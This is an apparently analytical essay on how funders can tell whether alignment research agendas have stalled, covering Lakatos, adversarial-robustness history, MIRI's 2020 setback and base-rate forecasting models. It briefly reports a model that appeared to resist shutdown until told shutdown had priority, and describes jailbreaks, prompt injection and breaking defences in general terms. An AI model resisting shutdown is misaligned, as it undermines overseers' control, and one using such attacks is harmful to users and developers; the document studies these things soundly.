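An agenda has stalled only if people keep working on it while the amount of research needed before practical use stays the same. An agenda that misses its target dates can still be making progress. Nobody can observe the amount of remaining research directly, so a funder has to look for signs. Philosophers of science have faced a similar problem with theories, and Imre Lakatos gave one of the best-known answers.

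### Lakatos on progress and degeneration

Lakatos judged whole research programmes instead of single theories. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Imre Lakatos* explains, a programme has a hard core of claims that its members refuse to give up, and other assumptions that they adjust when a prediction fails. Adjusting them is often reasonable. For example, astronomers who see a planet stray from its predicted orbit should look for another body pulling on it before they give up Newton's laws.

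A programme is degenerating if its members only explain failures after the event, or if its new predictions keep failing. It is progressive if its new versions predict facts nobody expected and some of those predictions come true. Edmond Halley, for example, used Newton's laws to predict correctly when a comet would return. A prediction earns no credit if a rival programme makes it too, much as a new method earns little credit for matching a baseline.

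Most alignment agendas are meant to produce tools or proofs, so Lakatos's criticism of the philosopher Rudolf Carnap fits them better than the examples from physics. Carnap set out to show how evidence can partly confirm a scientific theory, which led to sub-problems and then to further sub-problems. He solved enough of them to make the programme look active, but ended up writing technical papers about drawing coloured balls from an urn. Lakatos accepted a change of problem if the new problem was at least as interesting as the old one, but he complained that work on Carnap's programme increasingly addressed problems the programme itself had created. A funder can check an alignment agenda for this by asking how many of the problems solved last year existed before the agenda did.

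The criterion describes how a programme is doing now and can't establish how it will do later. Lakatos accepted that a degenerating programme can recover, as did the one that explained differences between groups' IQ scores by their environments. Peter Urbach, with Lakatos's encouragement, argued in 1974 that this programme was degenerating. Only thirteen years later, James Flynn showed that scores had risen between generations by far more than heredity could explain, which put the environmental programme ahead.

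Paul Feyerabend, Lakatos's friend and critic, argued that the criterion was useless because a degenerating programme can recover. If funders cut off every degenerating programme, they will end some that would have recovered, and if they do nothing, the criterion makes no difference. Lakatos answered that it was for appraising programmes, not for giving advice, which more or less concedes Feyerabend's second point. The dilemma is less serious for a funder who can choose how much to give. Evidence of a stall might justify reducing ten grants to two, which leaves room for a recovery at a much lower cost.

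### Five signs to check

Five observable signs might show that an agenda has stalled:

- Scores on the agenda's own measures improve while results on outside tasks don't.
- The same obstacle returns under a new name.
- Researchers redefine the goal to fit what they have achieved.
- The test problems stop getting harder.
- The founders leave or change direction.

Sparse autoencoders are a clear example of improving internal scores. They got better at reconstructing a network's activity throughout 2024 but still performed worse than simple probes. Research on adversarial inputs has a much longer record and allows a fairer test of the signs that an agenda has stalled.

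### Thirteen thousand papers

In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues found that tiny changes to an image could make a neural network misclassify it. In one well-known example, a network correctly labels a photograph of a cat with 88 percent confidence, then labels an almost identical photograph "guacamole" with 99 percent confidence. That mistake is harmless, but researchers hoped that preventing such errors would make networks reliable in settings that matter. Waseda University's *New pages* reports that a list of papers on adversarial examples had 13,697 entries when updates stopped in September 2025.

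Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher now at Anthropic, kept that list and has broken many of the proposed defences. Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce its error, and an attacker can use the same procedure to adjust the image to increase the error. Anyone who can train a network can therefore attack it, so a bad defence should be easy to spot.

Researchers still published many bad defences. In a 2019 talk, *Lessons Learned from Evaluating the Robustness of Defenses to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini counted several hundred papers on defences and reported that others had quickly broken most of the defences. Slides for another talk, *Making and Measuring Progress in Adversarial Machine Learning*, compare the field's six years of work with the much more impressive progress of image generators in three, and raise the question of whether the field has made any progress. Carlini and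 three colleagues then tested 13 defences from leading conferences between 2018 and 2020 and broke all of them, according to the slides of *Deep Learning* (2021).

A later example comes from *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, in which Carlini warned alignment researchers not to repeat that field's mistakes. A defence published at a top security conference classified 92 percent of ordinary images correctly. In the defence paper's own evaluation, accuracy rose to nearly 100 percent under attack, which should have been a warning because an attack ought to lower accuracy. Carlini changed one character of the code to reverse the attack's direction, and accuracy fell to 5 percent.

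The best defences were improving rapidly even while so many defences were being broken, so the breaks did not prove a stall. The usual measure is robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 photographs, the share that a network still classifies correctly after an attacker changes each colour value by up to 8 steps. In a copy of the RobustBench leaderboard that Carlini posted, the best figure is 44.0 percent for 2018, 59.5 percent for 2019 and 65.9 percent for 2020. Nobody had this measure in 2019, because it relies on a standard attack, AutoAttack, that was released in 2020. A count of broken papers therefore reflected the field's standards fairly well but showed little about the progress of its best work.

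Progress then slowed: the record on this CIFAR-10 test rose by nearly 22 points in the two years to 2020, but by only about 9 in the next four. It was 66.6 percent in 2021 and 71.1 percent in 2023. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 robust image classifiers with ordinary ones. The best robust classifier scored 75.3 percent, and the newest entry dated from 2024. Carlini had once thought that the early results, extended in a straight line, pointed to about 90 percent by the time of the talk to alignment researchers.

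Some of this slowdown comes from the test. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained networks of many sizes on different amounts of artificial data and fitted a formula to the results. In its basic form, the loss, a measure of error, is

L = A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ + E,

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and E is what remains however large both become. The formula implies that robust accuracy levels off near 90 percent. In a small trial, people also scored about 90 percent, because the attack had altered roughly a tenth of the images so much that the original label no longer fitted.

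If 90 percent is a realistic maximum, scores were 46 points below it in 2018, 24 in 2020 and 15 in 2024. Researchers closed nearly half of the gap in the first two years and about two fifths of the remainder in the next four. Progress still slowed sharply, though less than it appears from the raw scores.

Closing the remaining gap by the same route would take an enormous amount of computation. Bartoldson and colleagues reached 74 percent with 300 million artificial images and more than 10²¹ computing operations. They estimate that matching people would take about 10³⁰ operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best processors then available. Better algorithms could reduce this, and the team matched the previous record with 20 percent less training computation. But the estimate is nearly a billion times what the team used, so the field needs new ideas.

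Making a network robust also lowers its accuracy on unaltered images. The most robust network in Bunzel's comparison classifies 93.6 percent of them correctly, compared with 99.5 percent for the best ordinary network. The average robust network scores 12 points below the best ordinary network and about 8 points below an ordinary network of the same design. Bunzel complains that papers on robustness seldom report this comparison, so readers can't tell how much accuracy they would lose by using a defence.

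Adversarial robustness research on CIFAR-10 looks close to stalling on its present path, even though its standard score kept rising. Nobody had solved the test, so researchers had good reason not to make it harder, and the slowdown is visible only because they kept it the same. An unchanged test is a warning sign only once methods do well on it and researchers still don't replace it.

### The same obstacle in language models

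Much of the field has moved on to language models, where the same weakness appears in forms such as jailbreaks and prompt injections (instructions hidden in a web page or email that the model reads). Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that these problems are harder to define, solve and evaluate than the problem of altered photographs, which is still largely unsolved.

Some proposed fixes are familiar too. Several recent defences look for a pattern in the model's internal activity that indicates a harmful request. Rando and colleagues point out that earlier researchers tried to detect altered images in much the same way, until better attacks defeated those detectors. They also cite evidence that the new defences aren't reliable.

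A stall may also be harder to notice in research on language models. Carlini could tell within two days whether a defence for images worked, but doubted that anyone knew how to do this for a language model. Text is made of separate words, so an attacker can't change it gradually towards an error, and there is no formula for deciding whether an answer is harmful. Rando and colleagues report that people were still finding better attacks than automated methods could. This may be changing, since Anthropic says its internal method for finding jailbreaks now matches its bug bounty programme.

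Rando and colleagues present the opposing case fairly. Defenders of the field say that it has moved from a toy problem to the real one, so slower progress is to be expected, and that newer models are harder to attack than older ones. Rando and colleagues reply that newer models have improved in the average case, but that most models still produce harmful output under a determined attack. Both sides seem right. Fewer successful attacks help a company that faces many careless or lazy attackers, but they aren't much progress towards a model that no attacker can break.

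This obstacle matters to other alignment agendas because many of them need some component to withstand an adversary. Carlini advised alignment researchers to choose problems that don't also require solving adversarial examples. For instance, if an agenda uses one neural network to judge another's honesty, and the network being judged can search for inputs that fool the judge, the agenda also depends on solving the robustness problem, which is still unsolved.

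### When a goal changes

The goal of unlearning research has become broader and less exact. At first, it was to make a model indistinguishable from one that had never seen a particular piece of training data, and researchers found exact solutions for simple models. With language models, the goal became to remove whole subjects, such as knowledge of bioweapons, and nobody has defined exactly what that means.

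Unlearning research has fallen short of its larger aim of removing knowledge from models. Neel Nanda told Wiblin that the field should rename itself "knowledge suppression". If a model knows that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, current methods work rather like adding a strong instruction not to mention Paris, while the original knowledge stays in place. Someone with full control of the model can break the suppression fairly easily.

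Nanda's new name would be an improvement, even though it redefines the goal to fit what researchers have achieved. Suppression may be useful to developers who offer a model only through their own servers, but those who publish the weights need to know that it isn't removal. A smaller goal is a bad sign mainly when researchers keep the old name for it, or when nobody needs the smaller result.

### MIRI's research after 2017

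In 2017 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the first organisations to work on alignment, began research into new foundations for AI. The aim was to make systems that would be easier to understand and align than those built by ordinary machine learning. MIRI kept most of this work private.

In December 2019, MIRI looked healthy from the outside. It was about to have a research team of 20 and was raising money to hire more people. It told supporters that it was making "steady progress", though it was disappointed with the concrete results. A year later, MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) announced that the project had "largely failed". Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, said that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in the project to keep it as their main work. Some staff left, some tried to rescue the research, and others started looking for something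 new.

None of the five signs would have helped an outsider much before that announcement. MIRI published some interesting theory in 2020, including new mathematical frameworks for describing agents and their uncertainty, but warned that its public work was not representative of all its research. The best clue was steady progress alongside disappointing results, but one would expect that both from a group solving problems of its own making and from a sound but difficult project in its early years.

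Soares's statement is strong evidence of a stall, because a research organisation has an incentive to present its work favourably to donors. It is much weaker evidence about the agenda's research distance, since Soares did not know whether to blame MIRI's execution, the difficulty of the subject or the underlying theory. Another group could try the same ideas if MIRI executed the research badly, but nobody should if the theory is wrong. Soares still had some hope for the theory.

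The decision also depended on how much time MIRI thought was left. Suppose a project needs another 200 researcher-years and has ten researchers, so it will take 20 years. Its leaders should carry on if they expect dangerous AI in 30 years, but may well stop if they expect it in 15, even though the remaining research is the same. MIRI said it stopped partly because progress was slow relative to its expected timeline. In January 2024 its chief executive, Malo Bourgon, announced that policy and public communication would now take priority over research, because the alignment field was very unlikely to make enough progress in time.

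### A false alarm

Neural networks looked like a failed idea more than once before 2012. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved in their 1969 book *Perceptrons* that simple networks can't compute some basic functions. Backpropagation, a training method that became popular in 1986, let networks with more layers learn such functions. But networks with many layers still learned badly, and by the early 2000s most machine-learning researchers preferred other methods, such as support vector machines.

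In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton entered a neural network in ImageNet, a contest to recognise objects in photographs. Its error rate was 15.3 percent, compared with 26.2 percent for the runner-up. Much of the design dated from the 1980s. The main differences were 1.2 million labelled training images and graphics processors fast enough to make use of them.

A careful observer in 2005 could have found reasons for hope about neural networks. Banks had been using Yann LeCun's networks to read handwritten cheques since the 1990s. In 2003, a Microsoft team's network misclassified 0.4 percent of images in a standard collection of handwritten digits, compared with 0.56 percent for the best support vector machine. Neural networks were therefore beating strong competitors on some outside tasks. Computing power and data, the two things holding the method back, were also getting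 cheaper every year for reasons unrelated to neural networks.

Several leading researchers also stayed. From 2004 the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research funded a small group around Hinton, LeCun and Yoshua Bengio. The grant kept an unfashionable agenda alive at low cost.

### Failure without a stall

In the 1920s the mathematician David Hilbert wanted to write all of mathematics as a formal system, then prove that the system could never produce a contradiction. The proof had to use only simple, finite reasoning that no sceptic could doubt. The programme had a clear goal and was making progress. Wilhelm Ackermann and John von Neumann found consistency proofs for restricted parts of arithmetic, and in 1928 Hilbert believed their work had nearly proved all of arithmetic consistent. In 1929 Mojżesz Presburger showed that a simple procedure can decide every statement about whole numbers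 that involves addition but not multiplication.

Kurt Gödel announced his first incompleteness theorem in September 1930 and published the full results in 1931. He proved that any consistent formal system with enough arithmetic leaves some arithmetical statements undecided and can't prove its own consistency. The finite reasoning Hilbert had in mind seemed to fit inside such a system, so it couldn't prove the system's consistency either. Hilbert's goal was therefore unattainable as he had stated it.

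| Sign | Neural networks, about 2005 | Hilbert's programme, 1930 | Adversarial robustness, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside results lag behind internal ones | no | no outside task to check | yes |
| Same obstacle returns | yes, in training many layers | not obviously | yes |
| Goal shrinks to fit results | no | no | no, it grew |
| Tests stop getting harder | partly | no | yes, but unsolved |
| Founders leave | several stayed | no | many turned to language models |

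Results on outside tasks separate neural networks from adversarial robustness better than any other sign in the table. They can't help with Hilbert's programme, which had no outside task. Its only warning sign was that every success covered a weaker system than the one Hilbert cared about. For example, Presburger found a decision procedure for arithmetic without multiplication, but no such procedure exists once multiplication is added.

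Signs of stalling show how fast an agenda is progressing, but they can't show that its goal is impossible. Someone has to try to prove that. Gödel, whose incompleteness theorems showed that Hilbert's programme could not succeed in its original form, later recalled that he had started out trying to advance it. A funder of an alignment agenda with a similarly absolute goal, such as a complete explanation of every network, could reasonably pay a few people to look for an impossibility proof. Even if they found one, the agenda might still leave something valuable. In 1936 Gerhard Gentzen proved the consistency of arithmetic by allowing a somewhat stronger form of reasoning, and Hilbert's methods grew into a lasting branch of logic.

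### Why people change direction

Researchers may change direction because the old path failed, because a better opportunity appeared, or because somebody else will do the work anyway. If the path failed, more work remains than people thought, or the path leads nowhere. A better opportunity elsewhere doesn't change how far the old agenda is from practical use. If others are about to do the work, the agenda may be closer to practical use than before.

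| Change | Old path failed | Better opportunity | Others will do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI ends its focus on its 2017 research, 2020 | yes | no, it was still looking | no |
| Google DeepMind's team gives up full reverse-engineering, 2025 | yes | yes | no |
| ARIA cancels its machine-learning strand, 2025 | no | partly | yes |
| ARIA turns from gatekeepers to cybersecurity, 2026 | its assumption about companies did | yes | no |
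| Adversarial researchers turn to language models | few describe it that way | yes | no |

The DeepMind team's reasons are mixed. Nanda thinks the most ambitious version of interpretability is probably dead, because the barriers are too great to overcome before companies deploy human-level AI. Like MIRI's, that judgment depends on a deadline as well as on the research. The team also found that simple methods often worked. In one case, a model appeared to resist being shut down. A colleague of Nanda's read its written reasoning and found that it was confused about which instruction took priority. The model stopped resisting once it was told that shutdown mattered more than the task. A team can have good reason to switch to such methods even if its old agenda is going well.

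ARIA's machine-learning strand became unnecessary as general-purpose models improved, which brought that part of the agenda closer to practical use. ARIA's other change, giving up on gatekeepers, reflected lower odds that anyone would use one and did not change the research problem.

A group's stated reasons for changing course need some caution, since it is more comfortable to announce an opportunity than a failure. One check is whether the group would return to its old work if it had more money. ARIA had money set aside for machine learning and moved it elsewhere. MIRI was well enough funded in 2020 to skip its usual winter fundraiser but changed course anyway, so a lack of funds can't explain the decision.

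## How can an unknown difficulty be turned into an estimate?

A funder can treat signs of stalling as a warning about an agenda, but to choose between agendas, they also need a rough estimate of each one's chance of success. When nobody can list the remaining steps, the simplest starting point is a base rate, the share of similar past efforts that succeeded.

### What became of promising discoveries

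Medicine has some of the best records of what becomes of promising research. In *Translation of highly promising basic science research into clinical applications* (2003), Despina Contopoulos-Ioannidis and colleagues followed up 101 articles, published between 1979 and 1983 in six major basic science journals, that clearly promised a new way to treat or prevent disease. By October 2002, researchers had tested 27 of these discoveries in at least one published randomised trial, and 19 had at least one favourable trial. Five were licensed for clinical use, and only one was widely used.

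About 5 percent of the discoveries led to a licensed treatment in roughly 20 years. Those with no published human study after 10 to 12 years were unlikely to have one later. When one of the authors worked in industry, human testing came about eight times as fast, though companies may have backed the more promising discoveries.

In 2008 the same group took 32 treatments, each reported to be effective in an article with at least 1,000 citations, and looked up when each was first described or patented. The median gap between that date and the highly cited article was 24 years, according to Science-Based Medicine's *The life cycle of translational research*. The blog post *The Long and Winding Road(map)* (2008) objects that the citation requirement excluded important successes, such as bone marrow transplantation and monoclonal antibodies for cancer.

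The 24-year figure covers only treatments that someone had already reported as effective, so it isn't the expected wait for a new discovery. About 95 percent of the discoveries in the 2003 study had no licence after 20 years, and most of them will probably never get one. Some of the 32 treatments were also doubtful successes, because later evidence contradicted or weakened the original claim. Their median gap was 44 years, compared with 17 for the rest. Similarly, timing the alignment methods that developers now use would show how long the successes took, but not how many other methods failed to become useful.

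### The choice of comparison

Ineichen, Furrer and colleagues (2024), in *Analysis of animal-to-human translation*, followed 367 therapies from their first tests in animals. Of the therapies first tested at least ten years earlier, 50 percent had reached a human study, 40 percent a randomised trial and 5 percent approval. The median time to approval was 10 years. This is much shorter than 24 years partly because the count starts at the first animal study, which may come long after someone first describes a substance.

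The overall 5 percent approval rate averages over large differences between diseases. Regulators had approved 20 percent of the cancer therapies, but only 1 percent of those for diseases of the circulatory system, including stroke. A funder with a new stroke drug could use either 5 percent or 1 percent, since the drug belongs to both groups. Statisticians call this the reference class problem. A narrower class resembles the new case more closely but contains fewer examples. The cancer figure comes from just 15 therapies.

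The definition of success can matter even more. *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality* (Entwistle, Cowey and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 1,257 studies of treatments for acute injuries in small animals and found that 20 percent had led to human trials. It then examined 83 drugs that had reached human trials. Regulators had approved three of them, or 3.6 percent, as new drugs for the injury studied in animals. They had approved four more for the same injury, with caveats such as the approval predating modern trial rules, and 29 for a different condition. Counting all these approvals gives a success rate of 43 percent.

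Interpretability has the same ambiguity. Sparse autoencoders disappointed researchers who wanted better probes, but they proved useful for suggesting explanations and finding faults in data. Anyone compiling a record of past agendas would have to decide whether that counts as success, and how to classify agendas that ended for reasons unrelated to the science, as the OpenAI Superalignment team's did. *The 5% Problem* makes this point about medicine, where a therapy can miss approval because it lacks funding or is hard to manufacture.

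Mathematics may be a better comparison for the theoretical parts of alignment. Bergal's *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* describes a list of conjectures that the research group AI Impacts took from Wikipedia in 2014 and updated in 2020. The group also counted conjectures that are still open, since the age of each is a minimum for how long it will take to resolve. The share still unresolved halved about every 117 years. At that rate, an open conjecture has roughly a 0.6 percent chance of being resolved in any year and a 6 percent chance in a decade.

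Bergal warns that the list is biased. People may forget old conjectures that nobody solved, which would make the half-life estimated from the list too short. But hard problems may be more likely to become famous, which would make the estimate too long.

| Past cases | Success | Time allowed | Share that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promising findings in basic science journals | Licensed for use | About 20 years | 5% |
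| Therapies tested in animals | Approved | At least 10 years | 5% |
| Therapies tested in animals, cancer only | Approved | At least 10 years | 20% |
| Therapies tested in animals, circulatory diseases only | Approved | At least 10 years | 1% |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | Resolved | 10 years | 6% |

Three of these figures are close to 5 percent, but that is mostly a coincidence, since the periods and the definitions of success differ. They don't show that research in general has a 5 percent chance of success.

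People often call this kind of comparison "the outside view". Daniel Kokotajlo, who once encouraged people to use it more, argues in *Taboo “Outside View”* that the term now covers so many kinds of reasoning that it does more harm than good, and he recommends describing the reasoning more precisely. If a funder says that 5 percent is the licensing rate for medical discoveries published around 1980, a critic can explain why an alignment agenda is different, which is much harder to do if the funder says only that "the outside view is 5 percent".

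### Difficulty on a logarithmic scale

Owen Cotton-Barratt proposed a model for problems with no good reference class in the Global Priorities Project's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*. His examples include building an economical fusion reactor and writing down a concrete description of human values, where nobody knows how much work is needed, even to within a factor of ten. In the model, a problem has a fixed difficulty D. Researchers solve it when their total effort reaches D, and get nothing before that.

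Cotton-Barratt treats every doubling of effort as equally likely to be the one that succeeds, up to some limit U. Mathematicians call this a log-uniform distribution. Suppose researchers have already spent r without success. The chance that they succeed by the time the total reaches k times r is

P = ln k / ln(U/r).

The formula amounts to counting doublings. If an agenda has used 300 researcher-years and might need up to 300,000, that range spans about ten doublings. Doubling the effort to 600 covers one of them, so the chance of success is about 10 percent. Raising the total tenfold, to 3,000, covers a third of the range and gives a 33 percent chance.

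These figures assume that the goal is reachable. If there is a 50 percent chance that it isn't, they fall to 5 percent and 17 percent. In a reply to a reader, Cotton-Barratt suggested multiplying by the best current estimate of the chance that the goal is reachable. That estimate should fall as failures accumulate. If the total reaches 3,000 researcher-years without success, it drops from 50 to 40 percent, because failure was certain if the goal was unreachable and only two-thirds likely if it was reachable.

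Nobody knows U, but large errors in it have surprisingly little effect on the estimate. If U is 30,000 researcher-years, doubling the effort has a 15 percent chance of success, and if U is 3 million, the chance is 7.5 percent. Two people who disagree by a factor of 100 about the worst case therefore disagree by only a factor of two about the chance that the next doubling succeeds.

Under the model, an extra researcher-year is also more likely to complete a neglected agenda. After 300 researcher-years of work, the next one has about a 1 in 2,000 chance of completing the agenda, and after 3,000 the chance is about 1 in 14,000. A funder who thinks two agendas are equally valuable and equally uncertain should therefore put the next researcher on the one that has had less work.

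Cotton-Barratt points out that the model fails when people know how much effort some of the work will take. If a project contains a routine part that needs 1,000 units of effort, nobody will finish the project with 500. A safety guarantee for a power grid is probably such a project, because engineers would have to model the grid even if someone had solved all the theory. The model also assumes that nothing is useful until the end, which fits certifying a whole network better than looking for one suspicious concept.

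Failure can mean that the problem is hard or that researchers chose a bad approach. *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty*, by the economist Wu (2026), studies someone who can't tell which. Suppose that any approach has a 50 percent chance of being sound, and that the problem is equally likely to be easy or hard. A sound approach succeeds within a year 80 percent of the time if the problem is easy, and 10 percent of the time if it is hard. If a researcher tries approach A for a year and fails, the chance that A is sound drops from 50 to 35 percent. If the researcher then tries approach B for a year and also fails, the chance that A is sound rises to 39 percent, even though no one has done more work on A. The second failure makes it more likely that the problem is hard, and a sound approach to a hard problem would probably fail in its first year anyway.

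Wu proves that the best strategy in such cases alternates between trying new approaches and returning to abandoned ones. If the difficulty were known, it would never be worth returning to an abandoned approach. This is a reason to record why an agenda stopped, and to reconsider it if its successors fail too.

### Counting the failed years

Another model starts from the number of years people have tried. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, developed it to forecast when AI would match people at virtually every cognitive task, but the mathematics applies to any research goal. Let p be the chance of success that a well-informed person would have given the first year of work. After n years of failure, the chance for the next year is

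1 / (n + 1/p).

With p at 1/100, the chance falls from 1 in 100 at the start to 1 in 110 after ten failed years. Multiplying the chances of failure for m further years gives the chance of success at some point within them:

m / (n + m + 1/p − 1).

The rule adapts one that the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed for estimating the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow. Laplace's version starts with p at 1/2, which would give any research project, however ambitious, a 91 percent chance of success in its first ten years. That is absurd, so Davidson chooses p by looking at reference classes. The table shows how much the estimate depends on that choice.

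| First-year chance p | Chance of success in the first 10 years | Chance in the next 10 years, after 10 failed years |
|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 53% | 34% |
| 1/50 | 17% | 14% |
| 1/100 | 9% | 8% |
| 1/300 | 3.2% | 3.1% |
| 1/1,000 | 1.0% | 1.0% |

Ten years of failure should change someone's forecast much only if they expected quick success. Otherwise, the forecast stays almost the same. Two people who agree on all the evidence could reasonably forecast 34 percent and 3 percent, and the failed years do little to settle their disagreement.

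Davidson's own reference classes don't narrow this down much. One consists of ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build. Davidson lists 11 successes, with a median time of 75 years, and allows for failures missing from the list. This class suggests a p between 1/300 (conservative) and 1/50 (optimistic). The mathematical conjectures suggest about 1/170. Davidson calls all of these arguments "fairly weak".

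A commenter on *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a guide to the method, called the method useless because research has no clear-cut "first trial" whose chance of success anyone could judge. Davidson's report offers a partial answer, which is to estimate how likely success was within the first 20 years and work out p from that. The result is then nearly the same whether a trial lasts a month or a year. But someone still has to supply the 20-year figure, and the rule leaves out any evidence about how close researchers have come, so its result is a starting point that the forecaster can adjust using the milestones.

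The two models can disagree sharply. As failures accumulate under Davidson's rule, the chance that doubling the time spent will bring success approaches 50 percent. Under Cotton-Barratt's model, with the limit used above, the chance of success from doubling the effort is 10 percent, because that model gives much more weight to enormous difficulties. The data on conjectures don't clearly support either model, since old conjectures seem about as likely as new ones to be resolved in a given year. Growth in the number of mathematicians may explain this. If far more people work on a conjecture now than a century ago, its chance of being resolved each year can stay level even while the chance per researcher falls.

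Davidson also tried measuring trials by work instead of calendar years, with each 1 percent increase in total researcher-years counting as one trial. A fast-growing field then gets through many trials in a year. For AI, this raised Davidson's central estimate of success by 2036 from 4 to 8 percent. The choice matters for alignment agendas too, because the early years, when a handful of people worked on them, are very weak evidence of what a much larger field could do.

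### When several steps have to succeed

The chance of success falls quickly when an agenda needs several results. Suppose it needs three, and each has a 10 percent chance of success in any year that people work on it. Each result then has a 65 percent chance of arriving within ten years. If three teams work on the results at the same time, the chance that all three arrive is 0.65 × 0.65 × 0.65, or about 28 percent. If work on each result has to wait for the one before, and no more than one can succeed in a year, the chance is 7 percent.

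Multiplying the chances assumes the steps are independent. If a single insight would deliver all three, the true figure is closer to 65 percent. Multiplication can also count the same difficulty twice. Most finished technologies needed several steps, so a value of p taken from their history already allows for this. Dividing the new project into steps and multiplying would then make the estimate too low.

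With p at 1/300, Davidson calculated a 4.2 percent chance of human-level AI by 2036. Treating human-level AI as two independent achievements, while keeping the chance of success in the first 100 years the same, raised the estimate slightly, to 5.4 percent. Needing both achievements makes early success less likely, so more of the fixed total chance falls in later years. A funder who knows that several steps remain should go lower, but the number of steps alone doesn't justify a very small figure.

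### Work that more researchers can't shorten

AI systems that do research add a great deal of labour, which helps most with work that can be divided. Nate Soares of MIRI illustrated the limit with a hypothetical in which aligning AI takes 1,000 person-years. Of these, 900 consist of five-year pieces that many people can do at the same time, and the other 100 consist of four pieces that each take 25 years from start to finish. Dividing 1,000 person-years among 1,000 researchers suggests a wait of one year, but the wait would be at least 25 years.

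The forum question *How to parallelize inherently serial theory work* cites Soares's examples of work that has to be done in sequence, which are Einstein's general theory of relativity and Grothendieck's simplification of algebraic geometry. Soares also argues that alignment researchers don't "stack". In his experience, a talented newcomer usually starts a new line of research and does little to speed up an existing one. If that is right, an estimate based on total headcount will overstate the progress on any single agenda.

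AI could shorten sequential work in a way that hiring can't, because it may think faster as well as add workers. If a theory would take one person 25 years of thought, an AI system that works ten times as fast would need two and a half years. The gain would be smaller if much of the 25 years went on waiting for experiments, because thinking faster doesn't shorten a month-long training run.

Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* uses the example of improving a robot factory, where people must find, build and test each improvement, probably several times over. An accurate simulator would let them test many improvements at once. Without one, adding staff can't eliminate the time these steps take. The essay therefore treats "parallelization technology" as a separate input to research. Effective effort is limited by whichever is scarcer, labour or the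 means of dividing and combining it. Anthropic's agent teams, which let many AI agents work on the same project, are one example of this technology. Alignment researchers could benefit from them too, but would still have to wait for training runs and for evidence from systems in use.

### What AI did to old conjectures

Mathematics gives the clearest evidence that AI can speed up sequential thought. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture about distances between points that Paul Erdős had made in 1946. By July a counterexample found with Anthropic's model Fable had shown that the Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939, is false in three or more dimensions. In November researchers used AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which was 167 years old. If about 100 comparable conjectures were open, Bergal's half-life would predict roughly one resolution every 20 months, but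 AI helped produce three in seven months. The figure of 100 is a guess, and three resolutions would be less surprising if several hundred were open, but the old rate still looks much too slow.

AI has also solved problems beyond a few famous ones. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that models solved over half the problems in First Proof, a test of research-level mathematics, with varying amounts of human help. The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings* reports that the mathematician Timothy Gowers twice saw GPT 5.6 Pro solve, on its first attempt, a problem he had spent considerable time on. Years of human failure on a problem are therefore now weaker evidence that the next attempt will fail.

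These problems all came with an exact statement, though. Physics World points out that mathematicians also have to come up with interesting problems, which takes a broader set of skills than solving them. Much of alignment research is still at the stage of formulating its problems, and even a much better prover can't start work on a property such as honesty until someone specifies it.

### Why checking may decide which fields speed up

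AI also seems to be worse at judging whether safety research is worth doing than at solving a problem that someone has already stated. Anthropic tested this judgment with TASTE, a benchmark of 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety experiments. Experienced researchers decided which proposal in each pair was better, and Anthropic estimates that other researchers would agree with them 77 percent of the time. The models it tested agreed with them less often.

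The comparison is not quite fair to the models because only the human researchers discussed their judgments. According to a reply in the comments on *TASTE*, the post announcing the benchmark, the researchers agreed more often than chance only after discussing and revising those judgments. With only 92 pairs, random guessing would often score anywhere from 40 to 60 percent, so small differences mean little. Still, the result suggests that people also find these judgments difficult, which makes it hard to train or test an AI system on them.

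A simple calculation shows why the cost of checking matters so much. If an attempt costs a, checking it costs c, and a fraction q of attempts succeed, the average cost of one correct result is

(a + c) / q.

Suppose an attempt takes a researcher 100 hours and one in ten succeeds. If checking each attempt takes an hour, a correct result takes 1,010 hours on average. If checking takes 100 hours, a correct result takes 2,000. Now suppose AI reduces the time for an attempt to one hour. With one-hour checks, the total falls to 20 hours, about a fiftyfold improvement. With 100-hour checks, it falls only to 1,010 hours, about half the original total.

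This fits what happened in 2026, when AI produced enormous numbers of software proofs while progress on specifications was much slower. It also suggests that work on the Alignment Research Center's 432-parameter network might speed up next, because anyone can compare a proposed estimate with the network's measured accuracy. Finding jailbreaks might speed up too, at least where people can quickly agree that an answer is harmful. Explaining a circuit is harder to check, and deciding what "full understanding" should mean is harder still.

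Someone who shares Soares's view would say that this order puts the most important work last. If the hardest parts of alignment are theoretical and must be done one after another, automating the easy parts leaves most of the wait. An optimist can reply that theory becomes easier to check as soon as someone states part of it as a theorem, and that AI can then do in days what used to take years. Both could be right about different stages of the same agenda. Progress could be slow until people find the right definitions, and very fast afterward.

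Easy checking can also speed up the wrong work. AI agents could quickly produce many more designs like the sparse autoencoders that got better at reconstruction without becoming much more useful. Faster work will bring a field closer to practical use only if the test measures something overseers need.

### Adjusting the old base rates

Davidson's framework can allow for a change like this because it counts failures only from a chosen starting date, on the grounds that earlier failures are little evidence about the chance of success afterwards. If AI-run research is different enough from what came before, a forecaster could restart the count in 2026. With p at 1/10, ignoring ten earlier years of failure raises the chance of success in the next ten years from 34 to 53 percent. With p at 1/100, the chance rises only from 8 to 9 percent. A forecaster who thinks AI makes a big difference therefore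 has to raise p itself, and has no historical reference class for doing so.

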